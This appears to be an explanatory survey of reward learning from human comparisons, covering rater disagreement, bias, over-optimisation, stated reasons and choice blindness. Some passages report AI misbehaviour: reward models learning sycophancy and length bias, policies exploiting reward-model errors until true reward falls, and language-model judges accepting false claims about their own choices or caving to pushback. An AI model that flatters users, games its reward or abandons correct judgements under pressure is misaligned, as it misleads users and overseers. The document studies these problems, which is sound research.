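The cheapest way to detect non-attitudes is to ask some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. On a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250. A repeat test won't remove people for holding unusual views, but a spammer who always clicks the same answer will pass it, and so will two people who consistently interpret "helpful" in different ways.

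### One reward for people who want different things

Even when raters have settled preferences, they may disagree with each other. Suppose that 60% of the people asking about the kettle are in a hurry and 40% have never descaled one. They compare four replies: a short one, a medium one, the medium one with padding, and a full guide. Everyone always picks the reply that is worth more to them, and all pairs are equally common. The last column gives the rewards a Bradley–Terry model would learn from unlimited data.

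| Reply | Worth to hurried users | Worth to beginners | Average worth | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 0.54 |
| Short | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% | 0.32 |
| Full guide | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% | −0.32 |
| Padded medium | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | −0.54 |

The medium reply ranks first, though neither group likes it much. The short reply is worth twice as much on average and beats the medium one in 60% of direct comparisons. But everyone prefers the medium reply to its padded version, and those wins put it ahead of the other replies.

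*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this pattern is general. With unlimited data and a freely adjustable score for each reply, the Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rule favours replies that most people find acceptable. Critics of the rule complain that it rewards blandness.

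The result also depends on which alternatives are in the data. Without the padded reply, the short one would win 60% of its comparisons and the medium one only 50%. Halpern and colleagues consider this dependence a particular danger for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. Raters can also gain by lying. If the hurried users claimed to prefer the padded reply to the medium one, the short reply would rank first.

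Many developers reduce each set of votes to the majority choice before fitting the reward model. In the example, this ranks the short reply first because it wins all three of its comparisons, so the beginners get a reply that is worth nothing to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is and what instructions they had. They prove that no method can always recover the average worth of each option from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't show how much it mattered to the person.

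The HH-RLHF dataset contains hidden context, because some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on their choices isn't told which criterion each rater used. Reward models trained on this data were tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak was paired with one safe reply and one harmful reply. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher for 52% of the jailbreaks. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 4%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both sets scored the harmful reply higher for 25%.

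Their remedy is to learn a distribution of rewards for each reply instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the chance of preferring A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that people judged the reply by different standards. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

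r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²)

which is the share of the variation that the reply itself accounts for. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The drop revealed the mixture without anyone having to label it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distribution to make scoring more cautious. They scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution, which penalises replies that people disagree about. With a version that spreads probability over a set of fixed reward levels, this cut the jailbreak rate from 32% to 13%, while the ordinary model's rate was 25%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, two percentage points below the ordinary model's. They tested only the reward models and didn't train an assistant on them.

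Comparisons don't fully determine these distributions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that multiplying every mean and spread by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. They fix the scale by adding labels for whether each reply clears a low and a high standard of quality. If the standards are set at rewards of 0 and 1, and a reply has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 50% chance of clearing the second, its mean and spread must both be about 1. In their experiments, another reward model or a language model supplied these labels, so any bias in that model can carry over to the new one.

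A single mean and spread may also misrepresent how people's ratings are distributed. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human disagreement often forms clusters or opposing groups, which a bell curve would merge into one average. The paper's model can output several peaks, and does so more often for replies that people disagree about. But according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), choices between two replies can't identify hidden types of rater, and developers need rankings of at least three replies. Developers who know each rater's aim can avoid this problem by recording it and fitting a separate reward for each aim.

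Overall results can hide disagreement between raters. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two pools of raters disagreed substantially about individual items but ranked six language models identically. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have changed the ranking with a probability of 0.86.

### Raters who reward agreement or length

Raters sometimes share a preference that developers don't want a model to learn. A rater who can't check a claim may favour the reply that matches their existing beliefs. A reward model that learns this preference will encourage *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed existing comparison data and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes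 preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

Length misleads a reward model in a similar way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the bias toward length to longer replies being more likely to contain what the rater wanted. Length therefore helps predict which reply the rater chose, but a policy can add words without adding information.

These biases come partly from the reward models as well as from the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of replies that differed mainly in one of five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Reward models and other models of human preference favoured the version with more of the feature over 60% of the time, and they disagreed with human judgements in about 40% of cases. Across a set of training comparisons, these features correlated slightly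 negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but clearly positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). Much of the bias therefore seems to be causal confusion, in which the model gives too much weight to cues that people barely used.

One way to test whether a reward model favors length itself is to pad a reply with empty sentences and see if its score rises. In Bharadwaj's study, training on extra pairs in which the padded or flattering version is marked as worse reduced the model's disagreement with people, but only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Subtracting a penalty for each word is simpler, but it also lowers the scores of replies that need to be long. Neither remedy can correct a bias that nobody has identified.

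### Pushing the policy too hard

Training a policy on the reward model makes all these errors worse. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training the policy to seek the highest scores favours both kinds of reply. *Over-optimisation* is the point at which further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward.

With the KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each reply's probability under the reference policy by exp(k · r̂) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where k = (1 − λ)/λ and λ is again the weight on the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives a mediocre reply 69.9% of the time, a good one 30% and a terrible one 0.1%, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the terrible reply a 3.

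| Pressure k | Share of terrible replies | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.03 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 55% | 2.05 | −2.33 |

At first the policy improves, mostly by replacing mediocre replies with good ones, but later it gives the terrible reply most of the time. Accuracy tests would almost certainly have missed the reward model's error, since only about one in 500 pairs drawn from the reference policy would contain that reply.

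Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. It labelled the comparisons for training smaller reward models, and the researchers then optimised policies against the smaller ones. When they did this by generating n replies and keeping the one with the highest score, the stand-in's reward followed the curve

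true reward = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The reward peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d · (a − b · ln d). Larger reward models generally allowed more improvement before the decline.

In one set of reinforcement-learning runs, adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the true reward reached at a given distance from the starting policy. In that setting, the penalty offered little benefit over stopping earlier. Developers still have to decide when to stop, and they can't use the learned reward to do so because it keeps rising. They need fresh human judgements of the current policy's replies.

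Researchers have more recently tried to make the reward model itself harder to exploit. Fang and colleagues report that their method improved policies on four datasets where raters disagreed, both with reinforcement learning and with picking the best of several replies. But a spread learned from rater disagreement doesn't show when the reward model is unreliable on replies that no rater has seen. For those, developers need a measure of the reward model's uncertainty, such as the disagreement between several separately trained models, which Christiano and colleagues used to choose which questions to ask raters. Even that measure can fail if all the models learned the same wrong feature from the same comparisons.

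## Adding a reason to each comparison

Reply A was both short and bulleted, so brevity and lists were equally likely reasons for the user's choice. If the user adds "because it's shorter", most people would know that brevity was the reason, but an agent needs a rule for using the remark. The rule depends on how the user gives the reason. They might pick the feature that mattered, tick reasons on a list or write a sentence. A fixed list is easier to turn into a formula, but a user who writes freely can mention something the designers never thought of.

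### Asking which feature mattered

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) added a second question to each comparison. After choosing between two drives by a simulated car, the person says which feature was most responsible for the choice. The reward function has seven features, including the car's speed and its distance from other cars.

They model the answer as another noisy choice, this time between features:

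P(f | w) = exp(β_f · w_f · |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|) / Σ exp(β_f · w_i · |Φ_i(A) − Φ_i(B)|)

The sum runs over all the features i. The product of a feature's weight and the difference between the two options is that feature's contribution to the gap in reward. People are therefore unlikely to name a feature they care about if the options hardly differ on it. The parameter β_f sets how reliably they name the biggest contributor. (A disliked feature has a negative weight, so the formula then needs the absolute value of the whole product. Basu and colleagues use that version when they estimate β_f from people's answers.)

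In the kettle example, the replies differ by one unit on each feature, and we can set β_f to 1. If brevity matters, the contributions are 2 for "short" and 0 for "list", so the user names brevity with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.881. If lists matter, the probability of naming brevity is 0.119. If neither matters, both contributions are zero and the user names one of the two features at random.

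| Hypothesis | After the comparison | Chance of naming brevity | After the reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brevity matters | 0.389 | 0.881 | 0.686 |
| Lists matter | 0.389 | 0.119 | 0.093 |
| Neither matters | 0.221 | 0.5 | 0.221 |

The reason separates brevity from lists but adds no evidence that either matters. The second comparison earlier gave the same probabilities, so the reason only saves writing two more replies.

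"Neither" stays at exactly 0.221 only because the list has two features. With a third feature that the replies share, such as politeness, a user who cared about none of the features would name brevity only a third of the time, and "neither" would fall to 0.175. An "I don't know" option would matter more, because if such users always chose it, any stated reason would rule out "neither" and brevity would rise to 0.881.

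Basu and colleagues tried such an option in simulation. When users could skip feature questions whose answer was a close call, the probability the robot assigned to nearly correct weights rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the robot also accounted for likely skips in choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.23, about as bad as asking no feature questions. They suspect the cause is the rule for choosing questions, which selects those likely to eliminate the most candidate reward functions.

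Ten students then answered 20 questions with the feature part and 20 without it. In new situations, the students preferred the car trained with feature questions over the other car 74% of the time. Those questions asked for two answers instead of one, so the students also did more work to train that car.

In a pilot study, people's comparisons were more reliable when they were also asked a feature question, with an estimated β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For a reward gap of one unit, this means people would choose the better drive 99.6% of the time instead of 83%. Thinking about features may have helped, but the pairs were probably also easier, because the system picks pairs that differ in only a few features when it plans to ask about them.

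Someone still has to write the list of features in terms that people understand. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) automates this step with a method that finds the dimensions that matter in a set of choices, describes each in plain language, and lets people correct what the model has inferred about them. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these corrections improved the model's predictions of choices it had not seen.

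### Asking which option is better on each feature

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, go further and ask for a comparison on individual features. A person choosing between two mushrooms might say that they prefer A overall, that A has the better colour and that B has the better smell. The training loss combines both kinds of answer:

loss = (1 − b) · (loss on whole options) + b · (loss on features)

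Both parts use the Bradley–Terry formula, and the feature part applies it to one feature at a time. Peng and colleagues found that b = 0.5 worked best. The method needs a reward function that adds up a separate reward for each feature, so it doesn't suit someone who prefers footballs to basketballs but has no opinion about size or bounciness.

The method also uses what the user leaves out. If the user says they chose the kettle reply for its brevity, the method treats the list as irrelevant to that choice. It then swaps the list between the two replies and keeps the preference for the shorter one. This creates the training pair that the agent was missing, in which a short reply without a list beats a long reply with one. With four unmentioned features, one answer can produce up to 15 extra pairs, one for each combination of swaps.

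The risk is that people name the main reason and omit a lesser one. Suppose that a user gives a weight of 2 to brevity and 1.5 to the use of lists. They would truthfully name brevity but choose the short reply in the swapped pair only 62% of the time at β = 1. The training data would still record a definite win for the short reply. If several such features were all swapped against the preferred option, the recorded verdict could even be wrong.

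In simulations with six mushroom features, the full method needed fewer examples than learning from comparisons alone. Its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, which makes sense because most swaps are then safe. The method also did better on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 inferred the relevant features from descriptions people had written, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops".

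Peng and colleagues also split 36 people into three groups of 12 and gave each group a different type of question. People who described the important features were not significantly slower or more frustrated than people who made plain comparisons, but those who judged the options on every feature were significantly slower and more frustrated. With only 12 people per group, a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance. The participants also worked from reward functions that the researchers had given them, so the study shows that people can explain a known rule, which may be easier than explaining their own taste.

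### Ticking reasons on a list

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to compare pairs of drives by a simulated off-road robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People chose the better drive in each pair and gave their reasons by ticking all the tags that applied, such as "safe clearance", with one click each.

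Their reward model is a small neural network with two outputs. One gives the reward for each step, and the other predicts which tags the person ticked for the preferred drive. The loss is

loss = preference loss + 0.2 · tag loss + 0.001 · regularisation

The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the tag loss is a cross-entropy for each tag. The regularisation term penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps.

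The tags influence the reward only indirectly. The reward and tag outputs share a hidden layer, so training on "safe clearance" tends to make that layer represent clearance, but the reward need not depend on it. The tag output also takes only the preferred drive as input, even though a reason like "shorter path" compares two drives.

Nayak and colleagues collected 350 human-labelled queries and kept 10% for validation. They trained the reward model with and without each extra term, then trained policies on the ordinary task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three judges compared matched drives without knowing which policy had produced each one.

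| Reward model trained on | Judges' preference (0.1) | Judges' preference (0.2) | Success rate (0.1) | Success rate (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons only | 33.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Comparisons and tags | 65.4% | 66.6% | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Comparisons and regularisation | 68.3% | 81.8% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| All three | 67.2% | 80.0% | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Tags helped a lot when they were the only addition. But regularisation, which takes no human effort, scored at least as well with the judges. Adding tags to regularisation lowered the judges' score by one or two percentage points, well within the variation between judges. The full method kept the robot furthest from obstacles at both settings, so it may have learned something about clearance from the tags. With a few hundred comparisons, it makes sense to try regularisation before collecting tags.

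### Turning a sentence into a direction

A free sentence doesn't come with a feature number. ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, gets around this by representing sentences and trajectories as vectors in the same space. A pretrained language model, which stays fixed, turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable network turns each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ), and the reward is

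r(τ) = φ(τ) · θ

ReCouPLe then splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it. The first part must be some multiple c of ψ. For the remainder to be perpendicular to ψ, (φ − cψ) · ψ must be zero, which gives c = (φ · ψ) / ‖ψ‖². So

φ∥ = [(φ · ψ) / ‖ψ‖²] ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Taking the dot product of each part with θ splits the reward too, into a reason-aligned reward r∥ and a remainder r⊥.

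For example, suppose the person prefers trajectory A = (2, 3) to trajectory B = (1, 0), where the reason axis is ψ = (1, 0) and the task vector is θ = (1, 1).

| Trajectory | Total reward | Reason-aligned reward | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the total difference, which is 4 here. That difference gives A a 98% chance of winning and a loss of 0.018, so training would hardly change this model, even though three quarters of the difference is unrelated to the stated reason.

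ReCouPLe's *reason loss* applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the reason-aligned reward alone. The difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance and a loss of 0.313, so training still has something to improve. A second term discourages the remainder from explaining the choice, and it comes in two versions:

- The equality version penalises the squared difference between the remainders, here 3² = 9. Training pulls the remainders together while the reason loss pushes the reason-aligned rewards apart.
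- The inequality version only asks that the reason-aligned difference be larger than the other one. Its loss is −ln of the logistic function of 1 − 3 = −2, which is 2.127, plus the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The equality version suits pairs that differ in little besides the stated reason. If the options also differ in other ways that matter to the person, it penalizes the model for reflecting those differences in its rewards. A last term applies when the reason-aligned share of a trajectory's reward rises above a set limit, which prevents the model from leaving the rest of the task out of the reward. For A, that share is 2/5.

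The reason-aligned reward is (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖². If the reason vector ψ and the task vector θ are at right angles, this reward is zero for every trajectory. ReCouPLe therefore relies heavily on the fixed language model to represent valid reasons as vectors that point in roughly the same direction as the task vector.

### Swapping the colours

The researchers tested ReCouPLe on a simulated robot arm facing two cubes, where the task was always to handle the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing. They then swapped the colours, so a reward model that had learned colour instead of size would favour the wrong cube. Here are the accuracies on swapped pairs after training with 1,000 comparisons on each of two tasks:

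| Method | Pick | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, each task separately | 0.540 | 0.830 |
| Bradley–Terry, both tasks together | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| Reason as an extra comparison | 0.620 | 0.800 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality version | 0.633 | 0.807 |
| ReCouPLe, equality version | 0.820 | 0.940 |

Every method scored at least 0.94 on pairs with the original colours. The fairest baseline for ReCouPLe's 0.820 on Pick is 0.600 rather than 0.540, because training on both tasks already gives a model some evidence that colour doesn't matter.

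The method in the third row adapts Peng's approach by training the model to score the preferred trajectory higher along the reason's direction, without restricting anything else, and it barely helped. Removing the second term from ReCouPLe had a similar effect, cutting average accuracy on swapped colours from 0.872 to 0.726. ReCouPLe's accuracy depended on also stopping the model from using other features.

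The advantage shrank when training included all four tasks. ReCouPLe's equality version scored 0.773 on Pick, against 0.707 for joint Bradley–Terry. On Pull it scored 0.860, below both joint Bradley–Terry (0.907) and the extra-comparison method (0.913). The gap was much wider when the input was camera images, which make colour more conspicuous. Bradley–Terry trained on Pick alone got only 17% of the swapped pairs right, so it usually followed the colour. ReCouPLe got 71% right after training on two tasks and 96% after training on four.

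A shared reason can also carry over to a new task. In another test, the models trained on pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it over a wall, and then had to judge lifting it with no wall. ReCouPLe's equality version scored 0.663 and joint Bradley–Terry scored 0.547, while guessing would give 0.5. But ReCouPLe did worse than Bradley–Terry on one of the training tasks, pushing around a wall, where it scored 0.843 compared with 0.893.

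A program generated all of these reasons. For the cubes, it attached the same sentence, "the cube is larger", to every comparison. For the puck tasks, it calculated how much each component of the true reward favoured the winner and drew a reason from a softmax over those amounts, much like Basu's model of people.

When only 25% of the pairs had reasons, the equality version still scored 0.783 on Pick. But every reason was the same correct sentence, so a quarter of them contained everything the full set did. Real reasons vary from pair to pair, so leaving most of them out would probably reduce accuracy more. When the researchers replaced the single sentence with 16 paraphrases per task, including "smaller cube is not picked", accuracy on Pick rose to 0.867. This shows that the method works with varied wording, but all 16 paraphrases still expressed the right reason.

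### Reasons that people wrote

In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) showed crowdworkers pairs of videos of a robot moving between people towards a goal, and asked half of the workers to explain their preferences in their own words. GPT-4 identified the features each explanation mentioned, whether the person approved, and whether each feature's value was high or low. The system then found the stretch of the preferred video where that value was most extreme. For "moved at a slower pace", it would look for the slowest stretch and train the reward model to score it higher. A reason can thus identify both a feature and when in the clip it mattered, which a comparison of whole clips can't do.

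Each group of 20 people gave 400 answers. The robot trained with explanations settled at a reward of just over 0.8, against about 0.6 without them. People left the explanation blank in nearly 40% of the cases where they had a preference, so a method for real users has to work when reasons are missing. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader about the features 86% of the time, but in about 12% of cases it found a feature the person hadn't mentioned. Holk and colleagues consider this more worrying than missing a feature, because it trains the reward model on something nobody said, whereas a missed feature still leaves the plain comparison. Even if the explanation is read perfectly, it helps only if people know why they chose.

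Reasons are also becoming common in data for language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes *Community Alignment*, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons. People explained their choice in 44% of them.

Evidence that such reasons improve training is mixed. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had language models write a reason for each choice in two existing datasets. They added the reasons to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts the assistant on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The chance of seeing both a choice and its reason is the chance of the choice times the chance of the reason given the choice. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the loss for each pair is

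loss = −ln P(A ≻ B) − γ · ln π(reason | prompt, A ≻ B)

The second term trains the assistant π to explain the choice, and γ sets the term's weight. On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, while 3,000 pairs were enough when reasons were included.

The content of the reasons mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons between pairs, the resulting model won less than 1% of its contests against the one trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reversed reasons won 10%. Training with reasons also made the assistant's replies shorter. On the first dataset, the average reply was less than a fifth as long as with ordinary DPO, and Just and colleagues note that replies become much shorter when the reasons mention conciseness. Shorter replies are an improvement if people chose the preferred replies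 for being concise. But a language model wrote the reasons after the choices were made, so they may reflect that model's bias toward concise replies instead.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model on about 6,800 comparisons to write out the reason given by the person who made the choice, and then give the verdict. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, below both the same model trained to give only the verdict (90.0%) and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model (91.5%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the model works out why a reply is better more effectively on its own than by imitating human explanations. They caution that the dataset is small and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked. The dataset's successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), limits each reason to one or two sentences, which cut the average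 length from 483 characters to 215.

The overall score combines opposite effects on different kinds of question. Training on reasons lowered accuracy on mathematics and code from 90.9% to 84.9%, but raised it from 80.0% to 82.2% on the hard chat questions, where both replies are good or the worse one is designed to look better. The gain is small and comes from a single experiment, but it is on the questions where a reward model is most likely to reward the wrong feature.

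## Testing whether stated reasons are the real ones

When the user said "because it's shorter", the agent's probability for brevity rose from 0.389 to 0.686. If the list had really swayed the user, that update went the wrong way, and any method that builds extra training pairs from the reason would copy the mistake into each of them. A stated reason can go wrong in four ways:

- The user invented it after choosing. Something else decided the choice, and brevity just sounds like a sensible explanation.
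- It is true but incomplete. Brevity mattered, but so did the list.
- It is too vague to use. "A is just better" doesn't pick out a feature.
- Having to explain changed the choice. The user went for the reply that was easier to defend.

An agent should ignore an invented reason, but it can learn from an incomplete one as long as it doesn't treat every unmentioned feature as irrelevant.

### Explaining a choice that something else decided

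In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by picking a plausible cause, and are right only when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice. In another of their studies, 152 students read an extract from a novel, some of them in a version that left out a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no measurable effect on the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read it said it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so those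 who had were probably relying on a general theory too.

The stocking study has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Stranger than Fiction* raises the possibility that position made the stockings look brighter to some people, who then chose them for their brightness. Their reason would be accurate even though the stockings were no brighter. It would also be more useful for reward learning than the choice itself, which could teach a reward model to prefer things on the right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that introspection gives access to the process of deciding, not its causes, so the study tested the wrong thing. This may be a good defense of introspection, but reward learning still requires knowing the causes.

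In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% when later reports were included. They explained the swapped choices with as much detail and confidence as the real ones. Some praised features that only the swapped-in face had, while others clearly described the face they had originally picked. The researchers called the failure to notice *choice blindness*.

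*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* replicated the result in Singapore with a computerised version, in which participants immediately noticed 16.9% of swaps. After they explained a choice, their liking for the face they believed they had chosen increased, whether or not it had been swapped. This increase lasted minutes but not days.

But people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated faces on a ten-point scale and later had to justify some ratings that the researchers had altered by three points. They missed nearly 41% of the alterations, but when asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one only 3% of the time. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that people's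 pupils widened after a swap even when they didn't report it, and that participants often kept quiet about swaps they had noticed. Together these results suggest that people know more about their choices than the 13% implies, although a wider pupil doesn't prove conscious awareness. Anyone reading the explanations still has the same problem, because a person can give a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make.

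### When people do know their reasons

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), the main reply to Nisbett and Wilson, argues that people can reliably report what they attended to and still remember. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer the answer and may get it wrong. "Why" questions often require this kind of inference. So do questions about a whole session, because people have to generalise from the few trials they recall. It is therefore better to ask annotators about one specific pair, straight after they choose.

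The best recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. They estimated attribute weights from each person's choices and compared them with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people only lowered the averages to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

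Other people who saw all of a chooser's choices and were paid for guessing the weights accurately did worse than the chooser. Their correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the choosers probably weren't just inferring their weights from their own behaviour. The choosers' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, though, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted it.

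These conditions favoured accurate reports, because a table listed every attribute and people were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. The stocking study, by contrast, tested an influence that nobody had listed. The two results are compatible if people know roughly how much they care about the features they are shown but overlook influences they never thought of as features.

Parents choosing schools did less well. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, their ratings of an attribute's importance correlated on average only 0.39 with the weights fitted to their choices. (This compares parents with one another on each attribute, so it isn't directly comparable with Morris's figures.) Replacing the fitted weights with the stated ones would have changed 16.4% of the predicted choices, so stated weights can be quite inaccurate and still predict most choices.

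*The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!* reports that when people compared images of nearly equal quality, they decided more slowly and gave more varied and less accurate reasons. An agent could therefore give less weight to reasons for choices between options that the reward model scores similarly.

### Swapped replies in preference data

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the swap on the kind of comparison used to train assistants. Fifty crowdworkers each judged 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. After some choices, they saw a single reply labelled as the one they had selected and had to justify choosing it. Four times per person, this was the reply they had rejected. Language models sorted the 200 resulting explanations, and Wu had the results checked by hand.

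| Content of the explanation | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says that this isn't the reply they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Describes the reply they originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped-in reply | 42 | 21% |
| Too general to match to either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

People failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then was shown one that called Lucifer a planet and praised that answer as "specific and accurate".

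But the 91% includes people who ignored the reply on the screen and correctly explained their original choice, so it isn't the share of false reasons. Of the 111 explanations that matched one reply and didn't mention a swap, 62% matched the reply the person had originally chosen. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the trick afterwards, so some people noticed more than they reported. The largest group of explanations was vague, even though the website enforced a minimum length.

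The experiment shows that detail and fluency are poor evidence that a reason is real. It doesn't show how often people invent reasons when nobody deceives them. Without a swap, someone who describes the reply on the screen is at least describing the one they preferred, though they may still name the wrong feature. The experiment also doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, since the swap came after them.

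Annotators who review their own past choices might therefore miss a software error that reverses those choices. Wu gives the example of a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that went undiscovered for months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half the examples.

### Language models as judges

Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't avoid the problem. Wu had fifteen models from eight companies choose between replies in 200 pairs and explain their choices, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other reply. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

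The models could still read their earlier answers, so they could spot the false claim without any insight into how they had chosen. In a second version, the models first gave a verdict without reasons. Acceptance of false claims rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all of them.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said the other reply was much better and told the model to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with valid data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Some of these changes could reflect real reconsideration, but a judge that gives in this often adds little to the opinion of the person asking. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

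### Why accuracy hardly moves when labels are wrong

Wu's third experiment tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters were trained on HH-RLHF after a random share of the labels was reversed. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs barely fell until the share was large.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If people prefer A with probability p and a share s of the labels is reversed, A wins in the data with probability

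q = (1 − s) · p + s · (1 − p)

If s is below 0.5, q is above 0.5 whenever p is, so with enough data the model will still put the replies in the right order. Accuracy measures only this order. But the fitted margin, ln[q / (1 − q)], shrinks. The last column below applies this formula to two replies whose true rewards differ by 2, as those of the kettle replies do if brevity matters.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy lost by the smaller model (percentage points) | Margin predicted by the formula |
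| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0 |

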